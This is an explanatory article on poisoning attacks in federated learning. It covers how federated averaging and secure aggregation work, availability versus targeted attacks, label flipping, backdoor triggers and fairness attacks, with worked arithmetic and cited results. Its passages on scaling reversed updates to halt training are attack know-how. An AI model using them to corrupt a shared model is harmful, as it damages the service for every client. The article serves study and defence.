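# Availability attacks and targeted attacks in federated learning, and why aggregate validation accuracy hides the targeted kind

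## How does federated learning work, and what can its server see?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners hold, without gathering the data in one place. The usual example is a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. The best training data for it is what people actually type, but that includes passwords, and few people would want a company to collect it. Instead, each phone adjusts a copy of the model to fit its own user's typing and sends only the adjustment to a central server, which combines the adjustments into one model for everybody. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), after the "loose federation" of devices that does the training.

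Clients are the participating devices or organisations, and the global model is the shared model. A client's update is the difference between the model it returns and the global model it received.

Keeping the data with the clients protects privacy but prevents the server's operator from inspecting it. A client that returns a harmful update changes the model for everyone. An attacker who controls some clients may want to make the model worse on most inputs (an availability attack) or make it fail only on chosen inputs (a targeted attack). Whether the operator notices an attack depends on what reaches the server and what the operator can measure there.

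### One training round

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training means nudging those numbers until the model makes fewer errors on a set of examples. Federated training does this in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the clients that are currently eligible. A phone might qualify only when it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
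2. The selected clients download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data, which gives it a slightly different model.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them. It may stop waiting for slow clients once enough others have reported.
5. The server applies the combined update to the global model, and the next round begins.

The formula in step 4 is the aggregation rule. The default is the weighted average that McMahan and colleagues named Federated Averaging. Say that client $k$ trains on $n_k$ examples, that the clients in the round have $n$ examples between them, and that client $k$ starts from the global model $w_t$ and returns the model $w_{t+1}^k$. The new global model is then

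$$w_{t+1}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^k \;=\; w_t+\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t .$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the update, and the two forms are equal because every client started from the same $w_t$. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, work with updates and add a server learning rate, which scales the combined step. They also observe that plain averaging was the only rule deployed applications used at the time.

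Take a model with a single parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients:

| Client | Examples | Value returned | Update | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.4 | +0.4 | 0.1 | +0.04 |
| B | 300 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.06 |
| C | 600 | 2.1 | +0.1 | 0.6 | +0.06 |

The contributions add up to +0.04, so the new global value is 2.04. Client A returned the largest change, but its small dataset gives it little weight; with equal weights the result would have been 2.1. In a real network the server does the same sum for every parameter, and even one of the small digit-recognition models in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had 199,210 parameters. The clients also supply the example counts, because the server never receives the data and cannot count the examples itself.

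Averaging two neural networks often fails to produce a working network, but it can succeed when both start from the same values. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The averaged model performed badly when the two had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. In each round of federated learning, every client starts from the same global model, so clients can do a good deal of training on their own before the server averages their models. In the paper's experiments, this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with averaging after every training step.

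### Phones and institutions

Federated learning has two main settings: cross-device, where the clients are phones or other consumer devices, and cross-silo, where they are organisations such as hospitals, banks or drug companies. The typical figures below come from Avent and colleagues and from *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021).

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
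|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Thousands to billions | 2 to about 100 |
| Clients in one round | About 50 to 5,000 | Usually all |
| Repeat participation | Often once in a whole training run | Most rounds |
| Identity | Server cannot single out a client | Server knows each client |
| Dropouts | 5% or more per round | Rare |

Google's Gboard keyboard is the best-documented cross-device system. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training one Japanese language model used 6,500 phones a round for 3,000 rounds, over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point in that time, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. The run had 19.5 million places (6,500 × 3,000), so a contributing phone took part a little more than twice on average,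 which leaves little history by which to judge a client.

Google has since moved Gboard training to a different design. Phones now encrypt their training examples and upload them once, and a program inside a trusted execution environment (server hardware that hides its contents even from the machine's operator) does all the training. Before uploading, each phone checks which programs can ever decrypt its data. The operator sees the results the program releases and which uploads went into each round, but not the contents of the uploads. This stretches the term "federated learning", which Avent and colleagues proposed defining as training that keeps raw data on the client. Daly and colleagues use a 2024 definition based on clients' control over their data instead of its location. Most research on attacks assumes the older design, in which clients compute the updates.

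Cross-silo learning has spread more slowly. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on such projects. They concluded that adoption was still limited and that the obstacles included trust, contracts and a lack of awareness.

Five drug companies recently used federated learning to refine OpenFold3, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them. Apheris, the firm that ran the training, describes it in *A new operational standard for industrial federation*. Each company trained on 16 graphics processors inside its own systems and returned updates of roughly 2 GB, and no round could finish until the slowest company had sent its update. In a later announcement, *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction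 of How Molecules Bind*, Apheris reported that the share of high-quality predictions had risen from 36% to 52% and said that four companies would start training a second model in September 2026. The accuracy figures are Apheris' own, and the Russian business outlet Инк cautioned that the work had not been peer reviewed and that independent researchers could not freely test the model.

Hospitals are also trying federated learning. Fred Hutch launched the Cancer AI Alliance with three other American cancer centres (Fred Hutch, 2026). Dana-Farber, another founding member, reports eight initial projects that use de-identified data from more than a million patients.

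### Why honest clients disagree

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. A company that trains in its own data centre can come close to this by shuffling its data before dividing them among machines. In federated learning, nobody can shuffle the data because they stay with the clients. One user writes mostly about football and another about work, and one hospital treats cancers that another rarely sees. Client data that differ in this way are non-IID. Clients also hold different amounts of data, because some people type far more than others.

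McMahan and colleagues express the IID condition in terms of training error. Let $F_k(w)$ be the average error of model $w$ on client $k$'s data and $f(w)$ its average error on all clients' data. If examples were assigned to clients at random, $F_k$ would equal $f$ in expectation. In the non-IID case, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$. The mix of data also changes with the time of day, because the server can only choose phones that are plugged in, and speakers of American and British English probably plug theirs in at different times.

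This makes it hard for anyone watching the updates to interpret an unusual one. In the worked example, client B pushed the parameter down while A and C pushed it up. B's users may write a different dialect, or B may be faulty or hostile, and an observer can't tell which from the value −0.2 alone.

### Secure aggregation

A client's update can reveal some of the data it was computed from. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model with one input per word, where a client's update has non-zero entries for exactly the words its user typed. The main remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but nothing about any single one.

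The three clients above can illustrate the core trick. Each client first multiplies its update by its number of examples, which gives 40 for A, −60 for B and 60 for C. Each pair of clients then agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If A and B agree on 500, A and C on 70, and B and C on 210, then A sends 40 + 500 + 70 = 610, B sends −60 − 500 + 210 = −350, and C sends 60 − 70 − 210 = −220. Individually, these numbers are useless to the server. Their sum is 40, because each secret number is added once and subtracted once, and dividing by the 1,000 examples gives the correct step of 0.04.

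A working protocol must also draw the random numbers so that a masked value contains no information about the original, and it must recover when a phone drops out halfway and leaves its masks uncancelled. Kallista Bonawitz and colleagues published a protocol in 2017 that copes with dropouts, and Avent and colleagues describe it as already in use on devices. Gboard's earlier system relied on this kind of protection because its server could otherwise have read each phone's upload directly. The protection also stops the server from comparing one client's update with another's, which makes attacks harder to detect.

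### What the server can measure

The operator's simplest check is to score each new global model on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples that it keeps. This works whatever the clients do, but the examples have to resemble the clients' data, and federated learning exists because the operator can't collect those data. McMahan and colleagues point out that the language in chat messages is quite different from the language in Wikipedia and other public text, so a keyboard model can do well on the public text and badly on phones.

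The operator can also send the model to clients that did not take part in training and ask them to score it on their own data. Avent and colleagues call this federated evaluation. The drug companies do something similar when they test each new release against their private benchmarks. This tests the model on the right data, but the server has to trust the scores that clients report, and an average over clients can hide a group for whom the model works badly. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists unexpected imbalances in accuracy among the drawbacks of federated learning.

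The server can also examine individual updates if no cryptography hides them, checking their size and direction and comparing them with one another. Before a full release, the operator can test a model on some users. Google did this with an English keyboard model on 3.5 million devices per test group, tracking typing speed and how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions.

Most of these checks produce some form of accuracy, the share of inputs that the model gets right. If a validation set has 1,000 photographs and the model labels 900 of them correctly, its accuracy is 90%. Aggregate validation accuracy is one such figure for a whole validation set, or one average over all clients. Recall for one class is the share of that class's examples that the model labels correctly. If 100 of the photographs show trucks and the model recognises 70 of them, its recall for trucks is 70%, however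 it labels the other photographs.

Research on attacks needs two more measures, mainly to study backdoors. A backdoor is a targeted attack that causes errors when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Clean accuracy, which many papers call main-task accuracy, is accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or otherwise targeted inputs for which the model gives the attacker's intended answer. If the attacker wants trucks with a certain sticker to be classified as birds, and the model does this for 45 of 50 such trucks, the rate is 90%. The test should exclude pictures of actual birds, since otherwise it would count correct answers as successes. A researcher who planted the backdoor can easily compute this rate, but a server operator usually cannot, because they don't have the triggered inputs or know the intended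 answer.

### What an attacker has to control

Attackers can corrupt a client's training data or its software. In data poisoning, they corrupt only the data, for instance by replacing correct labels with wrong ones (label flipping). The client then trains as intended on the bad data and returns the resulting update. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and can alter the update itself.

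Model poisoning is more powerful than data poisoning but harder to carry out. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a model poisoner sees the global model's parameters and predictions and can respond to them each round, while a data poisoner sees neither. A model poisoner can also submit any numbers as its update, whereas a data poisoner is limited to updates that the real training program would produce from some dataset. But a model poisoner has to break into the software on every device it uses. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely to be a major risk in cross-silo systems, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their machines.

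A federated system can guard against model poisoning and still be open to data poisoning. Daly and colleagues cite Intel's OpenFL, which can run the training program inside protected hardware on the client so that the server can verify the code before it accepts an update. The verified code will still train on whatever data it finds. The new Gboard system goes further because phones no longer compute updates and so have none to falsify, but a compromised phone could presumably still upload false examples.

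## What separates an availability attack from a targeted attack?

In an availability attack, the attacker wants the finished model to fail on as many inputs as possible, while in a targeted attack, the attacker wants it to fail on a chosen set of inputs and keep working on the rest. An attacker can pursue either goal by corrupting data or software.

To put this more exactly, let $D$ stand for the inputs that users normally bring to the model, and let $E_w(S)$ be the share of inputs in a set $S$ that model $w$ gets wrong. An availability attacker tries to steer training towards a model that achieves

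$$\max_w \; E_w(D).$$

A targeted attacker first picks a set $T$ and then looks for

$$\max_w \; E_w(T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_w(D \setminus T) \le E_{w_0}(D \setminus T) + \varepsilon .$$

Here $D \setminus T$ is everything in $D$ outside the chosen set, $w_0$ is the model the honest clients would have trained alone, and $\varepsilon$ is the small amount of damage outside $T$ that the attacker will accept. If the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, the attack success rate replaces $E_w(T)$. If the trigger is something the attacker adds, such as a sticker, then $T$ consists of altered inputs that may not occur in $D$, and the constraint covers all of $D$.

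The two attacks differ mainly in what constrains the attacker. A targeted attacker needs the operator to accept and release the model, so they have reason to preserve its ordinary accuracy. An availability attacker may also hold back to avoid notice, but this reduces the damage.

### Where the terms come from

In computer security, a system is available if its legitimate users can get timely and reliable service. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) applied the term to systems that learn, using the example of a program that detects intrusions in network traffic. An integrity attack causes the program to let an intrusion through as normal traffic. An availability attack leaves the program running but causes so many errors, both missed intrusions and false alarms, that nobody can use it. For instance, the program might reject so many legitimate web connections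 that the administrator has to switch it off.

In this scheme, an availability attack could also be "targeted", because Barreno and colleagues treated the breadth of an attack as a separate question, ranging from "targeted" to "indiscriminate". An integrity attack could let through one particular intrusion or any intrusion, and an availability attack could make the system useless to only one person or service, or to everybody.

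*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates these combinations with a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" can first send harmless messages that use the same words in another order. A filter that looks only at individual words then learns to treat those words as signs of legitimate mail, which makes this an integrity attack. Someone who wants to block legitimate mail can instead send spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam. This availability attack can target one expected message or most of the recipient's mail.

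The 2010 paper tied integrity to false negatives (harmful items that pass as harmless) and availability usually to false positives (harmless items that the filter blocks). This works when there are only two classes and one of them is harmful. It doesn't carry over to a model that labels photographs, because mistaking a truck for a bird is neither kind of error. The paper left models with more than two classes to future work, and later papers have extended the terms in different ways.

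### Two later taxonomies

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the American standards agency NIST, was published in March 2025 and covers attacks on training under four headings: availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. Availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a small number of chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes it on inputs that carry a trigger. Both are integrity violations, which the taxonomy defines as making a system produce outputs that serve the attacker's objective. Model poisoning is a means of attack, and the taxonomy lists it under both availability and integrity.

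So NIST largely merges the two questions that Barreno and colleagues had kept apart, treating broad attacks as availability violations and narrow ones as integrity violations. But it isn't consistent. One of its examples of availability poisoning is an attack that corrupts the training of detectors protecting industrial control systems, so that they later miss real attacks. Under the 2006 definitions, that would be an integrity attack.

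Shejwalkar and colleagues keep the questions separate and add a third, so that an attacker's objective has three parts:

- The security violation is integrity or availability. An integrity attack makes the model misclassify an input that somebody has altered in order to evade detection. An availability attack makes it misclassify unaltered inputs and so disrupts the service for honest users.
- The attack is discriminate if it aims at a specific set or class of inputs, and indiscriminate if it aims at all or most of them.
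- The error is specific if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and generic if any wrong answer will do.

Their test for integrity is mainly whether somebody has tampered with the input, whereas NIST's is whether the output serves the attacker. The two taxonomies therefore disagree about some common attacks:

| Attack | 2022 taxonomy | NIST taxonomy (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on most inputs | Indiscriminate, availability | Availability |
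| Errors on a chosen set or class | Discriminate, availability or integrity | Integrity |
| Backdoor with an added trigger | Indiscriminate, integrity | Integrity |
| Backdoor with a naturally occurring trigger | Discriminate, availability or integrity | Integrity |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call an added-trigger backdoor indiscriminate because the trigger works on any input that carries it. A sticker that makes the model label a truck as a bird would also make it label a ship as a bird. NIST describes the same attack as affecting a small set of inputs, because few inputs carry the sticker. Both descriptions are accurate, but "indiscriminate" here does not mean that the attack lowers accuracy across the board.

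Backdoors with naturally occurring triggers, which many papers call semantic backdoors, are harder to classify. The 2022 paper says they can violate either availability or integrity, but its summary diagram labels them only as availability attacks. "Availability attack" can therefore mean a broad loss of accuracy in one paper and a narrow, well-hidden error in another. For someone monitoring a model, the breadth of the damage matters more than the security term, and most research on federated learning contrasts "untargeted" with "targeted" attacks.

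"Targeted" also has a second meaning. In research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a trained model), a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer. Whether an attack does this is the third part of Shejwalkar and colleagues' scheme, and it does not depend on how many inputs the attack affects.

### Three ways to flip labels

Label flipping shows why the number of affected inputs and the choice of wrong answer should be considered separately. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, describes three versions of label flipping. Suppose the task is to recognise handwritten digits, with ten classes numbered 0 to 9.

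In random flipping, a malicious client replaces each correct label with a random one. One picture of a 7 might be labeled 2 and the next labeled 5. This is an availability attack because the attacker doesn't choose which inputs the model gets wrong or which wrong answers it gives.

Flipping labels by a fixed permutation gives each class a specific wrong label. Zhang and colleagues change label $l$ to $L - l - 1$, where $L$ is the number of classes. With ten digits, 0 becomes 9, 1 becomes 8, and so on. The attacker thus chooses a wrong answer for every input, and malicious clients that use the same rule mislabel examples in the same way. This is still an availability attack because it affects every class.

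In source-to-target flipping, the client relabels one class as another, such as every 7 as a 1, and leaves the labels of the other nine digits unchanged. This is a targeted attack because the attacker only needs errors on the 7s. It uses no trigger, so it is not a backdoor attack.

A client could also give random labels to its 7s and correct labels to everything else. This attacker would accept any wrong label for a 7, but the attack is still targeted because it is meant to cause errors only on 7s.

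| | Any wrong answer | A particular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Most inputs (availability)** | Random labels on every digit | Each digit $l$ becomes $9 - l$ |
| **Chosen inputs (targeted)** | Random labels on 7s only | 7s become 1s |

The row alone determines the kind of attack. Reporting only that a system withstood "label flipping" therefore omits the most important detail, which is whether the attack was targeted. Zhang and colleagues specify that their benchmark uses the targeted version. The two kinds of attack can also require different amounts of bad data. Vassilev and colleagues observe that an availability attack by label flipping may require a large percentage of poisoned examples, while several mislabelled examples can be enough to change the answer on a chosen input.

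### Data poisoning and model poisoning can each serve either goal

Label flipping is data poisoning, and the examples above cover both goals. Model poisoning can also serve either goal. A client that returns random numbers, or its honest update with every sign reversed, pushes the global model away from a good solution and makes it worse overall. A client that trains its copy to recognise a trigger and returns that update is attempting a backdoor. Some attackers combine the two methods by poisoning the data and then altering the resulting update.

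Researchers have tended to pair each means of attack with one goal. Zhang and colleagues find that model poisoning attacks are mostly untargeted, while attacks that use poisoned data, alone or combined with model poisoning, are typically targeted. Both patterns have exceptions. Shejwalkar and colleagues designed untargeted attacks that only flip labels, and NIST's taxonomy cites several targeted attacks that use altered updates.

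Pairing each attack goal with one attack method can mislead a defender. An operator who verifies the software on every client prevents model poisoning, but an attacker can still poison the training data for either an availability attack or a targeted one. An operator who finds flipped labels on one client can't tell from that alone whether to look for a general loss of accuracy or for errors in one class.

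### Triggers that honest users meet

In the standard picture of a backdoor, the attacker adds a secret, unusual mark to an input. Nobody else uses the mark, so nobody else sets off the error. NIST's taxonomy includes the added mark in its definitions: a trigger is something a person applies to or inserts into an input, and backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

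A naturally occurring trigger needs no such control. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, gives the example of a model that an attacker has trained to classify all green cars as birds. Anyone who gives the model a photo of a green car will get the wrong answer, even if they don't know about the attack. In NIST's terms, this looks more like subpopulation poisoning than a backdoor. Subpopulation poisoning is a type of targeted poisoning that affects every input with certain features.

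A model that misclassifies green cars doesn't work for the people who own them. This resembles the 2006 category of a system that is unusable for one person or service, which is why Shejwalkar and colleagues see a possible availability violation. The same corrupted model serves an integrity attack if the attacker drives a green car past a camera to avoid recognition, so the two cases differ only in who benefits from the error.

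Stating the goals as error rates lets us classify an attack without knowing who benefits. An attack on green cars is targeted because the model fails on the chosen set $T$, the green cars, but still recognises other cars. Unlike a secret sticker, this trigger appears in ordinary data, so an operator with enough photographs of green cars could find the error without knowing anything about the attacker.

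### Attacks on one group of people

An attacker can also target a demographic group. *EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) proposes a model poisoning attack that makes a model less fair to certain groups while keeping it useful overall. This fits the targeted objective because it harms a chosen set and limits harm elsewhere. But the attack has no trigger, and the attacker may not care about any individual answer. Instead, the model makes ordinary-looking mistakes at a higher rate across the whole group.

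*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler attack of this sort and a defence against it. One of its two datasets was COMPAS, which is used to study predictions of whether people will reoffend. The dataset records race as either African-American or other. Twenty clients trained in each round, and a fifth of them were malicious. In the basic attack, which is pure data poisoning, the malicious clients swapped the recorded race of the people in their data and then trained as usual.

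Their main measure of unfairness is the gap between groups in true positive rate, the share of people with a positive true label whom the model predicts as positive. A gap of 0.15 means that the two groups' rates differ by 15 percentage points.

Li and colleagues also studied dual-facet attacks, which aim to make the model both unfair and less accurate. In the split version, some malicious clients swap the race entries and the others return updates meant to lower accuracy. In the synchronous version, every malicious client does both. The table gives their results on non-IID COMPAS data for two aggregation rules, the usual weighted average and the median of each parameter across the updates.

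| Aggregation rule | Attack | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 65.50% | 0.152 |
| Average | Race entries swapped | 64.87% | 0.409 |
| Average | Split dual-facet | 54.58% | 0.034 |
| Median | None | 65.71% | 0.194 |
| Median | Race entries swapped | 65.35% | 0.139 |
| Median | Split dual-facet | 65.32% | 0.258 |

With averaging, swapping the race entries lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points and widened the gap by almost 26 points. A targeted attack would be expected to produce this pattern, but the gap is an absolute difference, so it can widen because the model does worse for one group or better for the other. The wider gap shows that the attack affected the groups unequally, but not which group it hurt or whether it raised either group's error rate.

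The dual-facet attack had the opposite effect under averaging. Accuracy fell most of the way to 50%, which Li and colleagues treat as complete failure on this two-way task, and the gap between groups nearly vanished. The attack's two goals had worked against each other, because a model that is almost equally useless to everyone shows little difference between groups. Such a small gap doesn't mean the model is fair, so the paper disregards fairness scores on COMPAS whenever accuracy is below 60%.

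Under the median rule, the same combined attack barely changed accuracy and widened the gap somewhat, to 0.258. The wider gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because swapping the race entries alone narrowed the gap under that rule, and changes of this size may partly be noise. But the difference in accuracy between averaging and the median is large. The attackers had the same goals in both cases, yet the outcome looked like an availability attack under averaging and at most like a targeted one under the median. An operator who sees only the outcome therefore can't always infer the attackers' intention.

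### A continuum between the two goals

Kairouz and colleagues argue that untargeted and targeted attacks lie on a continuum. An attacker might try to ruin the model for everyone except a small subset of clients. This begins as an availability attack, but it resembles a targeted attack because those clients get better accuracy than everyone else. Another attacker might target one specific feature that happens to be present in every example the operator uses for evaluation. The attacker intended a narrow error, but the attack is untargeted when measured on those examples.

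Both cases amount to changing the size of $T$, which can contain a single photograph, all photographs of green cars, all cars, or nearly every input. As $T$ grows, the constraint on the remaining inputs covers fewer of them. When $T$ includes every input, the constraint disappears and the targeted objective becomes the availability objective. Barreno and colleagues described the breadth of an attack as a continuous spectrum in 2006.

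This spectrum has no natural dividing point. An attack on one class out of ten is usually called targeted, but if that class supplies half of all inputs, the attack does as much damage as many availability attacks. An attack's position on the spectrum also depends on which inputs are counted. Suppose an attacker spoils a keyboard's predictions only for British English. This is a targeted attack on a minority for a company that scores the model on users worldwide, but an availability attack for a British company that scores the same model only on its own customers.

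## How does an availability attack degrade the whole model, and how many clients does it take?

In every round of an availability attack, the server averages honest updates, which move the global model towards correct answers, with malicious updates, which move it away. Every input passes through the same parameters, so if the malicious updates outweigh the honest ones, accuracy falls on nearly all inputs.

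The number of clients an availability attack needs depends mostly on how much each one can change the global model. A client that only flips labels has about as much influence as an honest client with the same amount of data, so the attacker needs a great many of them. A client that writes its own update can shift the global model by any amount if the server takes a plain average of the updates.

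### Label flipping as a vote

Suppose every client holds the same number of examples from the same distribution, and a fraction $f$ of the clients flips labels by a fixed permutation that turns every 7 into a 2. Across all the clients' data, a share $1-f$ of the pictures of 7s are still labeled 7, and a share $f$ are labeled 2. A classifier learns roughly how often each label occurs with a given kind of picture and predicts the most frequent one, so it keeps predicting 7 for these pictures until $f$ reaches one half.

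The updates balance out in the same way. Let $q_c$ be the share of 7s that carry label $c$, and $p_c$ the probability that the model currently gives to label $c$ when it sees a 7. Under the standard training loss, cross-entropy, an example labelled $c$ pushes the model's score for $c$ up in proportion to $1-p_c$, and an example with any other label pushes it down in proportion to $p_c$. The average push is

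$$q_c(1-p_c)-(1-q_c)\,p_c \;=\; q_c-p_c ,$$

which vanishes when $p_c=q_c$. If 30% of clients flip their labels, training settles where the model gives 7 a probability of 70% and 2 a probability of 30%. The attack has made the model less confident, but its answer is still correct.

Random flipping is weaker because malicious clients that draw each new label uniformly from $C$ classes sometimes draw the correct one. The correct label has a share of $1-f+f/C$, compared with $f/C$ for each other label. Its lead is $1-f$, which stays positive until every client is malicious. The table shows the shares for ten classes.

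| Malicious clients | Fixed permutation: correct label | Fixed permutation: wrong label | Random labels: correct label | Random labels: each wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 91% | 1% |
| 30% | 70% | 30% | 73% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 55% | 5% |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 37% | 7% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 19% | 9% |

With a fixed permutation, all the malicious clients train the model toward the same wrong label for each class, while random labels spread their influence across nine wrong labels. Both attacks have to outweigh the correct labels that honest clients hold for the same pictures. A backdoor with a rare trigger largely avoids this conflict because honest clients have few pictures containing the trigger.

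### What the calculation leaves out

The usual average weights clients by their number of examples, so $f$ should be a share of examples. *Poison to Detect* (2025), which proposes having clients flip some of their own labels as part of a detection method, gives the general formula. If client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples and flips a share $\beta_k$ of its labels, the overall flipped share is $\sum_k (n_k/n)\,\beta_k$. A malicious client has more influence if it has a large dataset, or merely reports having one. *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2023) leaves dataset size out of its aggregation formula for this reason.

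Even the overall share of wrong labels doesn't determine how much damage an attack does. Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack*, trained seven kinds of model on handwritten digits, with 10 and with 100 equally large clients. They varied the share of malicious clients from 10% to 100%, and the share of labels that each one flipped over the same range. If 40% of clients flip 20% of their labels, or 20% flip 40%, 8% of all labels are wrong, but for some models these two cases did different amounts of damage. A simple neural network lost accuracy very steeply at some point with ten clients, as expected from a vote, but more gradually with 100.

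Limited data is one reason accuracy can start to fall before $f$ reaches one half. If 40% of labels are flipped and the model has only ten training examples resembling a particular input, the wrong label will be the majority among them about 17% of the time. With 100 such examples, that falls to less than 2%. Large networks can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of learning the overall pattern.

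With non-IID data, the result can be unrelated to the number of malicious clients. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested this in *Federated Art Chase* with ten clients that held different mixes of simple drawings. They trained a model centrally to 97.5% accuracy, then had the clients retrain only its last layer for 50 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. This is a targeted attack, but the vote works the same way within a single class.

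| Malicious clients | Their share of all training examples | Share of circles relabelled | Circles the model called donuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

Perifanis and Pavlidis drew a new random set of malicious clients for each row. Five clients had no effect and three had a clear one, because the three happened to hold most of the circles. The effect on a given class therefore depends on the share of that class's examples that are mislabeled.

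Even when most labels are flipped, the effect can be slow to appear. In the three-client run, 64.3% of circles were mislabelled, so the calculation predicts that the model will eventually call most circles donuts. After 50 rounds it did so for only 12.6% of test circles, though the rate was still rising, from 11.8% at round 40. The model had initially classified circles correctly, and the flipped labels had not yet had time to change that. The test may also understate the effect, since 403 of its 500 circles had been in the original training data. Each row comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

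An attacker with the right data may need fewer than half of the clients, but even more than half may be too few if training stops early. *Poison to Detect* adds that when clients' data differ strongly, the disagreement between honest clients can reduce accuracy more than the flipped labels do.

### Why an altered update does more harm

Now take ten clients with equal weights, and suppose that each of the nine honest ones wants to raise a parameter by 0.4. The tenth client computes the same honest update, reverses its sign and sends −0.4. The average is

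$$\frac{9\times 0.4-0.4}{10}=0.32 ,$$

so the model still moves in the right direction, at 80% of the normal speed. If the tenth client multiplies its reversed update by nine and sends −3.6, the average is zero and the model stops learning. If it sends −8, the average is −0.44, and the whole system trains backwards slightly faster than it would have trained forwards.

In general, let a fraction $f$ of clients send $-\lambda g$ while the rest send the honest update $g$. The average is then

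$$(1-f)\,g-f\lambda g=\bigl(1-f(1+\lambda)\bigr)\,g ,$$

and learning stops when $f=1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$ this is one half, the same threshold as for label flipping by a fixed permutation. With $\lambda=9$ it is 10%, and with $\lambda=99$ it is 1%. A plain average puts no upper limit on $\lambda$, so a single client is enough in principle. The attacker needs little information, because the client's own honest update serves as an estimate of everyone else's. Zhang and colleagues list sign flipping among the simple, cheap attacks that can still cause significant disruption. They also find that aggregation rules based on robust statistics can counter it effectively.

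Honest updates are never identical, so a real attack won't cancel them this precisely. Precise cancellation isn't necessary, because a large enough error in almost any direction will ruin a model.

Data poisoning can't reach the same strength as easily, because the client's training program limits the effect of bad data. In the formula for label flipping, the push from one example is proportional to $1-p_c$ or $p_c$, and neither can exceed 1. Shejwalkar and colleagues give a simpler example, the function $\max(x,y)$. Its gradient with respect to each input is 0 or 1, so no dataset can make an unmodified training program compute a gradient of 50.

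A data poisoner can still strengthen an update by supplying more data. The training program adjusts the model after each small batch of examples, so a larger dataset means more steps in the wrong direction before the client sends its update. The results of data poisoning experiments therefore depend partly on how much poisoned data each client has.

### Losses measured at production scale

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on systems with far more clients than usual, only a few of which took part in each round. They split FEMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes sorted by writer, among 34,000 clients. They also used CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes, and Purchase, which has shopping records in 100 classes. All the data were non-IID, and the server took a plain average of the clients' updates.

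| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Clients per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Accuracy without attack | 83.4% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy with 0.1% of clients data-poisoned | 81.4% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with 0.01% of clients model-poisoned | 73.4% | 82.9% | 76.4% |

Data poisoning lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, while model poisoning lowered it by up to 10 points with a tenth as many clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, contrary to the common belief that one malicious client can stop it from working.

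Each poisoned client trained on about a thousand times as many examples as an honest one, with 20,000 rather than about 20 on FEMNIST and 50,000 rather than about 50 on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, with batches of ten and five passes over the data, an honest client took about 10 training steps per round and a poisoned one took 10,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 100 times the average client's data a realistic maximum, because phones can process only so much in a round. Under that limit they report negligible accuracy losses even with 10% of clients poisoned, although they note that under plain averaging the loss depends on the dataset. They recommend enforcing a limit on data per client as a low-overhead defence.

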